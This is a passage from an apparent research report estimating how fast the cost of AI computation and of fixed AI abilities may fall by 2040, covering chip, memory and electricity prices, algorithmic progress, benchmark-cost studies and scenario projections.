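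TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory and storage chips will take 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. Total spending is supposed to rise 50% in 2027, so their spending on everything else would have to fall by about 9%. In Bernstein's October estimate, memory and storage outside the AI chips make up only 24% of the price of a Vera Rubin rack. Cloud companies also buy ordinary servers, which need a lot of memory, but 68% still looks too high.

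TrendForce expects ordinary DRAM prices to keep rising through 2027, though more slowly each quarter, and its quarterly ranges add up to an increase of 8–31% over the year. Counterpoint expects prices to stabilize around the middle of 2027. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reports a gloomier view from industry sources, who expect the leading manufacturers to supply 30–50% less for two to three quarters. These forecasts are little help in predicting prices in 2040. The price rose because buyers were competing for almost the same amount of memory, and memory makers that can sell it for 4.5 times last year's price have a strong incentive to build more factories.

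### What chips rent for

The H100's rent rose in 2026, although an old chip should rent for less each year as better ones arrive. On September 7 it cost $3.28 an hour, 22% more than a month earlier, according to an index from the computing marketplace Ornn cited by 정 (2026) in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. Companies that couldn't get enough of the newer Blackwell chips were renting H100s, which had gone on sale four years earlier.

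Reported rents for an H100 chip vary by source. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares an index of actual deals in mid-October, at $2.74 an hour, with advertised prices, which had a median of $3.53. Even the lower figure shows how scarce computing was, because an H100 rented around the clock at that rate earns $24,000 a year, nearly as much as the chip itself cost in 2025, though the rent also has to pay for the rest of the server, the building and the electricity.

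Scarcity also kept renters from benefiting much from better chips. In September a B200 rented for $6.75 an hour, about twice as much as an H100. The B200 is about 2.3 times as fast by Nvidia's specifications, so a renter who switched got only about 10% more computing per dollar. A company that bought chips instead got 76% more computing per dollar from a GB200 than from an H100.

By the end of the year, the shortage of chips seemed to be easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply in November. Its December article *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who thought some AI startups had committed to more servers than they could use. Over 2026 as a whole, though, market rents rose while AI companies charged less for tokens, as Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring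 and crashing at the same time*.

### How far prices could fall without better chips

Google avoids Nvidia's margin by designing its own AI chips and paying manufacturing partners to make them. At Google's cost, its TPU v6e scores 5.9 on Epoch AI's scale of computing power per dollar, two and a half times as much as the GB300. If Nvidia's margin on the GB300 is also 80%, cutting it to 50% would reduce the price by a factor of 2.5 and make the two chips' scores almost equal. Epoch AI warns that an outside customer would pay more for a TPU than Google does. But Google has recently begun selling TPUs to other companies, which should put some pressure on Nvidia's prices.

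To see what this could do to the cost of computing, take Bernstein's October estimate for a one-gigawatt Vera Rubin site. With the financing and power prices in Epoch AI's cost model, it costs about $8.6 billion a year, of which the AI chips account for 40%. If Nvidia's margin on those chips is also 80%:

| Change | Fall in the site's yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Electricity becomes ten times cheaper | 5% |
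| Nvidia's margin falls from 80% to 50% | 24% |
| Nvidia sells the chips at cost | 32% |
| Nvidia sells at cost, and other memory and storage cost a quarter as much | 45% |

Even in the last row, computing is only 1.8 times cheaper, and Nvidia won't sell at cost for long. Shrinking margins can therefore provide only a small part of a hundredfold fall, and only once.

Someone who rents chips could save more, because the data center's owner also takes a margin. Epoch AI's one-gigawatt site has room for roughly 480,000 GB200 chips, which puts the owner's cost at about $2 per chip per hour. In September a B200, a very similar chip, rented for more than three times that. If competition brought rents down to the owner's cost and Nvidia's margin fell to 50%, the same chip would rent for about $1.50 an hour, less than a quarter of September's price.

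### Electricity per computation

Chips have also become more energy-efficient. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) finds that the number of 16-bit operations a leading AI chip can do with a given amount of electricity has doubled about every two years. The efficiency of a wider set of machine-learning chips has improved by 26% a year, according to a later analysis by Epoch AI and EPRI, an electric power research institute. The 26% figure may be the better guide to the average data center, which doesn't replace all its chips as soon as a better one comes out.

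In the cost identity C = N × (h + e × p), this progress lowers e, so the electricity bill for a computation falls even if the price of power, p, stays the same. Progress of 40% a year cuts the bill tenfold in about seven years, and progress of 26% a year does so in ten. If "energy ten times cheaper for training and running giant neural networks" means the electricity cost of a given amount of arithmetic, Kokotajlo's forecast could come true in the 2030s without cheaper electricity from solar power.

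Take a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s. An H100 can do about 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule (the energy a one-watt device uses in a second). If the chips reach 40% of their peak speed while drawing full power, they use about 50 million kilowatt-hours. The rest of the data center roughly doubles that, to 99 million. The table compares 14 years of cheaper power with 14 years of better chips:

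| Change over 14 years | Electricity for the run | Electricity bill |
|---|---|---|
| None, at 8.34 cents per kWh | 99 million kWh | $8.2 million |
| Electricity becomes ten times cheaper | 99 million kWh | $820,000 |
| Chips improve 26% a year | 3.9 million kWh | $320,000 |
| Chips improve 40% a year | 0.9 million kWh | $74,000 |

Companies have used such savings to train bigger models. The computation in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, so the power they draw has still grown 2.2-fold a year.

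Since 2023, chips' performance per dollar has grown faster than their energy efficiency. If that continued and the price of electricity stayed constant, the total cost of a computation would fall a great deal, but electricity would slowly become a larger share of it.

### Where the power goes

Less than half the power in an AI data center reaches the AI chips. Epoch AI estimates the breakdown at peak operation, mostly from Nvidia's designs for GB200 systems:

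| Use | Share of the site's peak power |
|---|---|
| AI chips | 41% |
| Other parts of the servers, such as processors and links between chips | 22% |
| Network switches and other computing equipment | 9% |
| Cooling, lighting and losses in power equipment | 29% |

(The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding.)

The last row corresponds to a PUE of 1.4, while Epoch AI's cost model uses 1.14. The 1.4 applies at maximum load and determines how big a grid connection the site needs. The electricity bill depends on the overhead over a whole year, which is the 1.14.

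PUE can't go below 1, so a site at 1.14 can save at most 1 − 1/1.14, or 12%, of its electricity by lowering its PUE. That would save Epoch AI's one-gigawatt site about $72 million a year, less than 1% of its total cost. Big cloud companies have already made most of the possible improvement, and very little of any tenfold fall by 2040 can come from cooling.

Lowering peak PUE is more valuable to a company that can't get enough power. Cutting it from 1.4 to 1.2 would let the company run 17% more computing equipment on the same grid connection.

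### Physical limits

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature, the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased. An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each 16-bit operation, some 250 million times as much. One operation erases many bits, so the true gap is smaller, but it would still be a factor of 250,000 if each operation had to erase a thousand bits. Fourteen years of improvement at 40% a year would reduce the energy per operation by a factor of only 111, so Landauer's bound won't stop progress before 2040.

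Conventional chips will run into trouble much earlier. A transistor has to switch with enough energy to stand out from random thermal noise, and the wires between transistors take energy to charge. Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated these costs in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), along with the current that leaks through transistors that are switched off. CMOS is the technology in practically all of today's chips. Their central estimate of the limit is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, about 200 times better than the chips of the time, and they thought the remaining room could plausibly be anywhere from 50-fold to 1,000-fold. Counting from the end of 2023, chips would reach the limit in these years:

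| Room for improvement in 2023 | At 40% a year | At 26% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50-fold | 2035 | 2040 |
| 200-fold | 2039 | 2046 |
| 1,000-fold | 2044 | 2053 |

Progress would probably slow well before the limit, since the last improvements tend to be the hardest. The 40% trend is therefore unlikely to continue to 2040 with conventional chips, though the 26% trend might. Even the most pessimistic row leaves room for a tenfold improvement from 2026, because an 18-fold improvement would still remain after three years of progress at 40%.

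#### Moving data

A chip uses power to fetch numbers from memory as well as to do arithmetic, and the energy efficiency of fetching has improved more slowly. In 2017, Mike O'Connor and colleagues at Nvidia and elsewhere put the energy needed to read high-bandwidth memory at about 4 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit, so fetching a 16-bit number takes about 63 picojoules. An H100 uses 0.7 picojoules for an operation, so one fetch uses as much energy as nearly 90 operations.

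When a chatbot writes a reply for a single user, the chip fetches each of the model's parameters for every token and does only two operations with it, a multiplication and an addition, so nearly all the energy goes into moving data. Companies reduce this share by serving many users at once. With 100 users, the chip does 200 operations for each parameter it fetches. Those operations together use about 143 picojoules, and fetching falls to roughly 30% of the total energy.

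The 30% spent on fetching limits the total gain if only the arithmetic improves. If arithmetic gets 111 times more efficient by 2040, as it would at 40% a year, and fetching doesn't improve, the total falls from about 206 picojoules to 64, a 3.2-fold gain. If fetching also becomes five times more efficient, the gain is about 15-fold. Shorter numbers help because there are fewer bits to move, and O'Connor and colleagues proposed a memory design that would use about half as much energy per bit.

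Memory speed is a separate difficulty. Longterm Wiki reports that chips' computing speed has doubled about every 2.3 years, but the rate at which memory supplies data has doubled only every 4.1 years. If both trends lasted 14 years, computing would become 68 times faster and memory 11 times faster. Chips would then have to do about six times as many operations with each number they fetch, or sit idle much of the time. Training and large batches of requests can often supply that many operations. An agent that has to answer one user quickly may not, so its computing will probably get cheaper more slowly than the chips' rated computing speeds suggest.

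## Algorithms: the falling cost of a fixed ability and the rising frontier bill

In 2020 OpenAI charged $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3. Its far more capable GPT-5.6 Luna costs $1, according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026). The price has therefore fallen 60-fold, or about twofold a year. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) compares the same $60 with the 10 cents Google charged for Gemini 2.0 Flash in early 2025, and finds a 600-fold fall in under five years.

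Price per token is a poor measure of a task's cost, because one model may answer a question in 50 tokens while another writes 50,000 before answering. The cost at fixed ability also includes the number of tokens used. In the cost identity, better algorithms mainly reduce N, the number of computations a task needs.

### Where the savings come from

Running a model takes about two operations per token for each parameter it uses, so developers try to get the same quality from a smaller model, partly by training it on more and better text. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of data, by a common rule of thumb. Suppose a model half the size needs four times as much data to match the original, which doubles the training computation. If the original was trained on 2 trillion tokens, the smaller model makes up for its extra training computation once it has processed 12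 trillion tokens for users. At a trillion replies a year of about 130 tokens each, that takes roughly five weeks.

Developers distill a large model by training a smaller one to imitate its answers. The large model has to exist first, which is one reason an ability is expensive when it is new and cheap soon afterward.

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. Du counts this as an 18-fold saving in computation per token. The real saving is smaller, because a conventional model of the same quality would need fewer than 671 billion parameters.

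Other methods lower the cost of running a model of a given size. Attention relates each new token to all the earlier ones, so the model caches its intermediate results for those tokens. Without the cache, writing 1,000 tokens would mean processing one token, then two, then three, and so on up to 1,000, or about 500,000 in all. Grouped-query attention lets several parts of the model share cached results, so the chip fetches less data. In speculative sampling, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass. Serving many users in one batch also lets the chip use each fetch of the parameters for all of them.

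Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT examined both kinds of saving in an early analysis of 2025 prices. The cost per parameter had fallen relatively little among high-quality models, so they thought these familiar techniques still had room to improve. They also found that input tokens were getting cheaper almost twice as fast as output tokens, so models that reason at length, which produce many output tokens, benefit less.

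### The price of a fixed benchmark score

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same group, measures the cost of running whole tests. It covers three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025: GPQA-Diamond (multiple-choice science questions at PhD level), a set of AIME competition math problems, and SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software). The researchers multiplied the number of tokens each model used, taken from Epoch AI, by the lowest price any provider charged at the time, taken from archived copies of the comparison site Artificial Analysis. They had 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA-Diamond, but only 21 prices for 19 models on SWE-bench.

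For each benchmark they fitted this equation:

log(cost of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The logit is ln(score / (1 − score)). It stretches the top and bottom of the scale, so going from 50% to 73% correct counts as much as going from 73% to 88%. With time in years, the cost of a fixed score falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year. The main estimates leave out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price:

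| Yearly fall in cost at a fixed score | GPQA-Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Best-value models | 5.3-fold (2.4–11.5) | 11.7-fold (5.3–25.9) |
| Best-value open-weight models | 4.6-fold (2.2–9.6) | 4.7-fold (1.9–11.3) |
| Best-value open-weight models, without the effect of cheaper chips | 3.2-fold (1.5–6.8) | 3.3-fold (1.4–7.9) |

The ranges in parentheses are 90% confidence intervals. The estimate for SWE-bench is a 4.7-fold fall in cost, but the interval runs from a slight rise to a 32-fold fall.

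The second row includes only open-weight models, to try to remove the effect of competition. When rivals catch up, a company with a leading model may cut its price even if its costs haven't changed. Anyone can download an open-weight model and sell access to it, so its price should already be close to the cost of running it. On AIME, prices fell two and a half times as fast for all models as for open-weight ones, which suggests that shrinking profit margins caused much of the drop on that benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond the difference was small.

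To isolate algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues then assume that chips get 30% cheaper a year at constant performance. But the Epoch AI analysis they cite found that performance per dollar rises 30% a year, which is only a 23% fall in cost. Using the 23% fall would raise their result to about 3.5-fold, and using the faster chip trend since 2023 would lower it to 3.1-fold, so threefold is a fair summary. The threefold figure already includes the switch to shorter numbers, so also counting that switch as progress in chips would count it twice.

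The restriction to best-value models matters more. It steepens the trend because the sample includes a newer model only if it is better or cheaper than its predecessors. When every open-weight model is included, the yearly fall in cost on GPQA-Diamond shrinks to 1.2-fold, and adjusting for cheaper chips leaves no algorithmic progress. The researchers reply that developers often optimize for other things, such as speed, and that customers choose the best value anyway. That is reasonable for customers who shop around, but the threefold gain applies only to the best-value models and overstates progress for the typical one.

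### Why Epoch AI's earlier range was so wide

Epoch AI previously found that the price of a given level of performance was falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the level. The price of matching GPT-4's score on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year.

The top of the range comes from only four models, released between May and December 2024, which Epoch AI used to track the price of matching GPT-4o on the science questions. The fitted price fell 53-fold in those seven months, from $11.09 to 21 cents per million tokens. At that pace, it would have fallen almost 900-fold in a year. The last of the four was Phi 4, a small model that cost 12 cents. At the bottom of the range, the price of matching an early version of GPT-3.5 Turbo on a coding test fell 27-fold in a year and a half, or ninefold a year.

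Epoch AI also compared prices per token, so a model that wrote ten times as many tokens to reach the same score looked no more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues count those tokens and cover almost ten times as many models per benchmark. Their data start later, so they miss any unusually fast price cuts in the market's first year or so.

But some of the spread is real. When Gundlach and colleagues group models into bands by GPQA-Diamond score, the price falls 31-fold a year in the highest band and 1.7-fold in the lowest.

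### Estimates from 2026

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of math, science and games of skill has fallen by an average of 13-fold a year since 2023. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, find that the pace depends on how long ago a model first reached the score. The cost of a new level of performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that the early fall is faster because companies can briefly charge a premium for something nobody else offers.

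Their most striking example is the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA-Diamond, which fell from 30 cents per question with an OpenAI reasoning model in January 2025 to $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later. At Luna's list price of $6 per million output tokens, $0.0004 buys fewer than 70 tokens, while 30 cents would buy 50,000. Most of the saving therefore probably came from answering with hardly any reasoning rather than from cheaper tokens.

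Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* describes a similar case. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, a newer model used 5 million tokens to match the score an older one reached with 43 million. The cost of reaching that score fell only about threefold in eight months, so each token must have cost nearly three times as much.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower decline in token prices. Zhu combines scores on 64 benchmarks into one measure of capability and estimates how the list price at a given capability changes from month to month. Between January 2025 and July 2026, that price fell about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. Tracking each model's own price would show a fall of only 7% a year, because companies seldom reprice a model and instead release a better one at a similar price.

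Zhu's index covers every model on sale, while Roodman looks for the cheapest way to reach a given score. Customers seem to behave more as Roodman assumes. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, a version of Zhu's index fell sevenfold a year when all models were weighted equally and about 22-fold a year when they were weighted by tokens bought.

Whether the fall has slowed depends on the measure. Zhu finds that the whole decline took place in 2025, half of it in two months when new models arrived, and that prices did not fall between January and July 2026. Du finds that quality per dollar improved about fourfold during 2024 but only 3.5% over the following year. But *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 blog post by the consultancy CatalystNeuro, says that cost per task is falling about thirtyfold a year and that the decline is accelerating.

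The fall in token prices has probably slowed, while the cost of a task has probably kept falling because models need fewer tokens, though this second claim is less certain. Zhu's own data do not establish any fall in cost per task, but they include only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's frontier and use token counts from the summer of 2026 for every earlier month.

Du's finding that flagship prices have barely fallen is weaker evidence of a slowdown. Du defines a flagship as a model that costs more than $5 per million input tokens, so any model whose price falls to $5 or less leaves the category.

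### What a benchmark price leaves out

A model can do well on a benchmark because its training data contained the questions. Zhu tested nine of the benchmarks that link older models to newer ones and found signs consistent with this in six. Removing those six hardly changes the ranking of the models, but it lowers the estimated yearly fall in price from 40% to 29%, and the interval around the estimate then includes zero.

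High benchmark scores also don't guarantee useful work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test of six models on real tasks from its staff. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of benchmark results.

Mira, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, objected that real work also requires retries and someone to check the result. Suppose a model succeeds on half its attempts, each attempt costs $1 in tokens, and a person spends $5 checking each one. A finished task then takes two attempts on average and costs $12. If tokens become ten times cheaper, it costs $10.20, only 15% less. A more reliable model would help much more than a cheaper one, because it would need fewer attempts and perhaps less checking.

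Another reader, Nils H. Lehr, pointed out that AI companies lose money, so part of a low price may be a subsidy from investors. If those subsidies have grown, costs have fallen less than prices. Prices can also fall faster than costs when profit margins shrink. In early 2025 the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 launched at 55 cents per million input tokens, when OpenAI's o1 cost $15. Du takes this as evidence that o1's price reflected market power more than cost. Prices for open-weight models avoid some of these problems, but the companies that host them may also sell below cost to win customers.

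Even the slowest of these estimates gives a tenfold fall well before 2040. If a cost falls by a factor of g each year, a tenfold fall takes log 10 / log g years:

| Estimate | Yearly fall | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, highest score band | 31-fold | 8 months |
| Roodman, average of five benchmarks | 13-fold | 11 months |
| Roodman and Bye, two years after a model first reaches the score | 4.7-fold | 1.5 years |
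| Gundlach and colleagues, algorithms only | 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, lowest score band | 1.7-fold | 4.3 years |
| Zhu, price per token at fixed capability | 1.7-fold | 4.5 years |
| Zhu, without the six suspect benchmarks | 1.4-fold | 6.8 years |

A tenfold fall in the price of electricity would cut the cost of computing by only about 6%. At threefold a year, algorithms save that much in about three weeks. Electricity has never become cheaper at anything like this speed. By Roodman and Bye's comparison, AI's price has fallen 54 times as fast as electricity's did in the century up to 1973, which implies that electricity got about 5% cheaper a year and took nearly half a century to fall tenfold.

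The lower rows are the better guide for a forecast to 2040. Both Epoch AI and the MIT group find that older abilities get cheaper more slowly, and an ability that is new today will be 14 years old by then.

### Training the same model with less computation

Researchers measure progress in training by the number of FLOP needed to reach a given level of performance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reviews the main estimates. In image recognition, the computation needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 model, fell 44-fold by 2019, or 1.7-fold a year. For language models, Ho and colleagues estimated a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year.

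Whitfill argues that the language estimate may be roughly ten times too high. Developers tended to adopt better algorithms and more computation at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. Spread over 11 years, a tenfold error would lower the pace only from 2.5-fold to 2-fold a year. Even at the lower rate, combined with chips that do 49% more computation per dollar each year, the cost of training a model to a fixed level of ability would fall to about a third each year.

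Developers with small training runs may not get all of these gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* retrained small models with individual innovations removed, and could account for less than a tenfold improvement this way. Much of the rest came from replacing LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time, with transformers, the design behind today's chatbots. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run.

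Suppose a new design's advantage doubles every time computation grows tenfold. A company that increases its training runs fivefold a year would see its measured efficiency improve 1.6-fold annually without inventing anything more, while a university that trains the same small model every year would see no improvement. Such gains lower the cost of the largest models much more than the cost of a fixed, modest ability, so the historical average probably overstates how fast small models have become cheaper to train.

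#### The acceleration of 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a record of how well its base models predict company code that wasn't in their training data. The measure is pretraining loss, which is lower when the predictions are better. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

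Most of this acceleration must come from better algorithms or better data, because bigger budgets can't explain it. In the usual scaling laws, loss falls by a roughly constant percentage each time computation doubles, and more slowly as it nears a floor. If fivefold annual growth in computation had produced the earlier trend, a trend seven times as steep would require computation to grow by 5⁷, or about 78,000-fold, a year.

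This doesn't mean that AI has become cheaper at the same pace. A record of loss over time doesn't show what each model cost to train, or how many FLOP an older method would have needed to match it. The improvement may also be larger for code than for other text, and a model with a lower loss can still be more expensive to run if it has more active parameters. If the gains hold up at a fixed budget, training efficiency is now improving far faster than threefold a year, but less than a year of data from one company is little to base a forecast to 2040 on. OpenAI thinks AI could conceivably bring a great many further advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

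### Why the bills keep rising

While each ability gets cheaper, the companies at the frontier spend more every year:

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computation in frontier training runs | 5-fold |
| Cost of frontier training runs | 3.5-fold |
| Cost of running the record-holding model on a benchmark | 3- to 18-fold |
| Anthropic's spending on computing | 4-fold |
| OpenAI's spending on computing | 3-fold |

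The first two rows, from Epoch AI, are consistent with each other. If computation grows fivefold a year and chips' performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold, cost grows 3.4-fold. At 3.5-fold growth a year, a $490 million run like Grok 4's would be followed by a $6 billion run two years later and a $74 billion run two years after that. Companies spend the savings from better algorithms, like those from better chips, on more capable models.

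Running the best model has also become more expensive. The third row comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who show how this can happen while tokens get cheaper. If the price of inference falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference, setting the record costs ten times as much as before. Their range is rough because each benchmark had only five to seven record-holders in the period.

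On GPQA-Diamond, scores at a fixed cost improved about half as fast as scores overall, so roughly half the progress was associated with higher spending. Spending mattered much less for AIME and SWE-bench. On AIME, a 10-cent model could match a $1 model's score about three months later.

The average cost of running SWE-bench stayed about the same over the period, and some models cost thousands of dollars to test. OpenAI spent around $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. A university lab's bill for testing the newest models may therefore not have fallen at all.

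Developers can now buy a better result by letting a model reason for longer. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) found that in robot-control experiments, more reasoning raised the success rates of Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 by 14.6 and 17.2 percentage points, and added about 90 cents to the cost of each attempt. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) gave five models budgets of $1, $5, $10 and $50 for each accounting task, and scores rose with the budget. But with budgets above $1, the models usually left some of the money unspent, and within a given budget, spending more on a task wasn't associated with a better score.

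Agents also take on work that earlier models couldn't do. If a model does a day's work for $50 and its predecessor did ten minutes' work for $2, the bill is 25 times higher, but the price of an hour's work has fallen by almost half.

### Rebound

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because they made steam power worth using in more places. Economists call this a rebound. Whether spending rises after a price cut depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use grows when the price falls 1%:

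new spending / old spending = (old price / new price)^(elasticity − 1)

If the price elasticity of demand is 1, a tenfold fall in price increases use tenfold and leaves the total bill unchanged. At 1.5, use grows about 32-fold and the bill rises 3.2-fold. At 0.5, the bill falls by the same factor.

Demand in the industry looks highly elastic. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If the cost of a fixed task falls threefold a year while spending grows fourfold, the number of tasks paid for would grow 12-fold a year, which implies an elasticity of about 2.3. With Roodman's 13-fold fall in cost, the elasticity would be about 1.5.

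These figures overstate how strongly customers respond to price. Anthropic's spending includes training, some of its growth came from taking business from competitors, and people also buy more AI because it can do new things. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled and that OpenAI's internal spending on coding agents is rising fast. Cheaper tokens made those agents affordable, but they also had to become good enough to use.

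The cost of a given task still falls during a rebound, but it can fall more slowly because the rebound keeps chips and grid connections scarce, as the rise in H100 rents in 2026 showed.

Spending can't grow fourfold a year for long. If Anthropic's spending on computing grew at that rate from about $40 billion a year in late 2026, by late 2028 it would be as much as the $715 billion that all the leading cloud and data center companies together planned to invest in 2026.

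## Putting the parts together: projections to 2040

For the hardware cost of a computation to fall tenfold between 2026 and 2040, the amount of computation a dollar buys has to grow 17.9% a year. At 10% a year, the cost would fall 3.8-fold; at 20%, it would fall 12.8-fold; and at the 49% of recent years, it would fall 266-fold. Nobody knows which rate will hold, so the projection below has a slow, a middle and a fast case.

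All three start from the cost identity, C = N × (h + e × p). Set the cost of a computation in 2026 at 100, of which electricity makes up 7, as in Epoch AI's model of a data center. Then:

cost per computation in 2040 = 93 / (1 + a)¹⁴ + 7 × (p / 8.34) / (1 + b)¹⁴

Here a is the yearly growth in computation per dollar spent on everything except electricity, b is the yearly growth in computation per kilowatt-hour, and p is the delivered price of electricity in 2040, in constant-dollar cents per kilowatt-hour. The cost of reaching a fixed level of ability also depends on how quickly better algorithms reduce N, the computation a task needs.

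| | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed growth in computation per dollar, excluding electricity | 10% a year | 25% a year | 49% a year |
| Assumed growth in computation per kilowatt-hour | 10% a year | 20% a year | 40% a year |
| Assumed electricity price in 2040 | 10 cents | 7 cents | 4 cents |
| Assumed fall in the computation a task needs | 1.2-fold a year | 1.5-fold a year | 2-fold a year |
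| Result: electricity price | 20% higher | 16% lower | 52% lower |
| Result: cost per computation | 3.7 times lower | 22 times lower | 263 times lower |
| Result: energy share | 8% | 10% | 8% |
| Result: cost at fixed ability | 48 times lower | 6,400 times lower | 4.3 million times lower |

The cost per computation falls tenfold by about 2032 in the fast case and 2036 in the middle one, but not until about 2050 in the slow one. The cost of a fixed level of ability falls tenfold by 2034 even in the slow case. The price of electricity doesn't fall tenfold in any of the cases.

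In the formula, buildings get cheaper per computation as quickly as chips do, which is a little too optimistic because a building's cost depends mostly on how much power the site draws. If the cost of buildings per watt stayed the same, the cost per computation would fall 19-fold in the middle case and 209-fold in the fast one.

### Where the rates come from

The fast case continues the recent trend in chips. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, performance per dollar has roughly doubled every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or grown 32% a year. The middle case is slower because part of that growth came from switching to number formats with fewer bits, and there is little room left to shrink them. The slow case is closer to an older forecast, Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, in which chips built from today's kind of transistor stop improving between 2027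 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ 32-bit operations a second. An H100 does about 7 × 10¹³, so under that forecast a chip could become 1.5 to 15 times faster than an H100.

Estimates of how fast chips' energy efficiency is growing differ. Epoch AI gives both a growth rate of 40% a year and a doubling time of 2.7 years, which is equivalent to 29% a year. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) finds that the energy a chip needs for a trillion 16-bit operations has fallen about 31% a year, so efficiency has grown 45% a year. But its series starts with the P100 of 2016, which had no tensor cores and used 14.14 joules. The A100 used 1.28 joules in 2020 and the B200 used 0.44 in 2024, so efficiency grew about 31% a year between them. The middle case assumes growth of 20% a year, to allow for further slowing as chips approach their physical limits.

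The lowest electricity price, 4 cents, lies between the 6.1 cents a grid customer would pay if solar power became ten times cheaper and the 2.8 cents that power from the off-grid system in Yuma would cost if panels and batteries both became ten times cheaper. The middle case's 7 cents is consistent with solar power that is two to three times cheaper, and the highest price, 10 cents, allows for expensive gas and rising grid charges.

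The rate of algorithmic progress is the hardest input to choose. The middle rate of 1.5-fold a year is at the bottom of the range that Gundlach and colleagues give for open-weight models. The slow rate is included in case small models benefit much less than large ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that training efficiency rose 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023, of which only 2.6-fold, or 9% a year, did not depend on the size of the training run.

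The fast case assumes a twofold reduction a year, although the central estimate is about threefold, because the compute needed for a fixed task can't keep falling threefold a year for 14 years. A short chatbot reply takes about 10¹⁴ FLOP, enough for a model that uses 385 billion parameters per token to write 130 tokens. At threefold a year, a model with only 80,000 parameters would have to write an equally good reply in 2040. At twofold, the model would have 23 million parameters, probably still too few to store the larger model's knowledge, and at 1.5-fold it would have 1.3 billion. Tasks that now take millions of tokens leave more room for savings, since a newer model can use fewer tokens as well as fewer parameters.

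### Which input matters most

The next table starts from the middle case and changes one input at a time, first to its slow value and then to its fast one.

| Input changed | Fall in cost per computation | Fall in cost at fixed ability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22-fold | 6,400-fold |
| Electricity price (10 or 4 cents) | 21- or 23-fold | 6,200- or 6,700-fold |
| Computation per kilowatt-hour (10% or 40% a year) | 18- or 24-fold | 5,200- or 7,000-fold |
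| Computation per dollar, excluding electricity (10% or 49% a year) | 4- or 124-fold | 1,200- or 36,000-fold |
| Algorithms (1.2-fold or 2-fold a year) | No effect | 280- or 360,000-fold |

Cutting the electricity price from 10 cents to 4 makes computation about 8% cheaper. In the middle case, hardware and efficiency gains reduce the cost by the same amount in five months. If the electricity price fell tenfold, as Kokotajlo predicted, computation in 2040 would cost 11% less than if the price stayed at 8.34 cents, a saving equal to about six months of progress. The rate of hardware improvement matters far more, since a computation costs 31 times as much if hardware improves by 10% a year as it does if hardware improves by 49%.

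### Will the cost of AI converge to the cost of energy?

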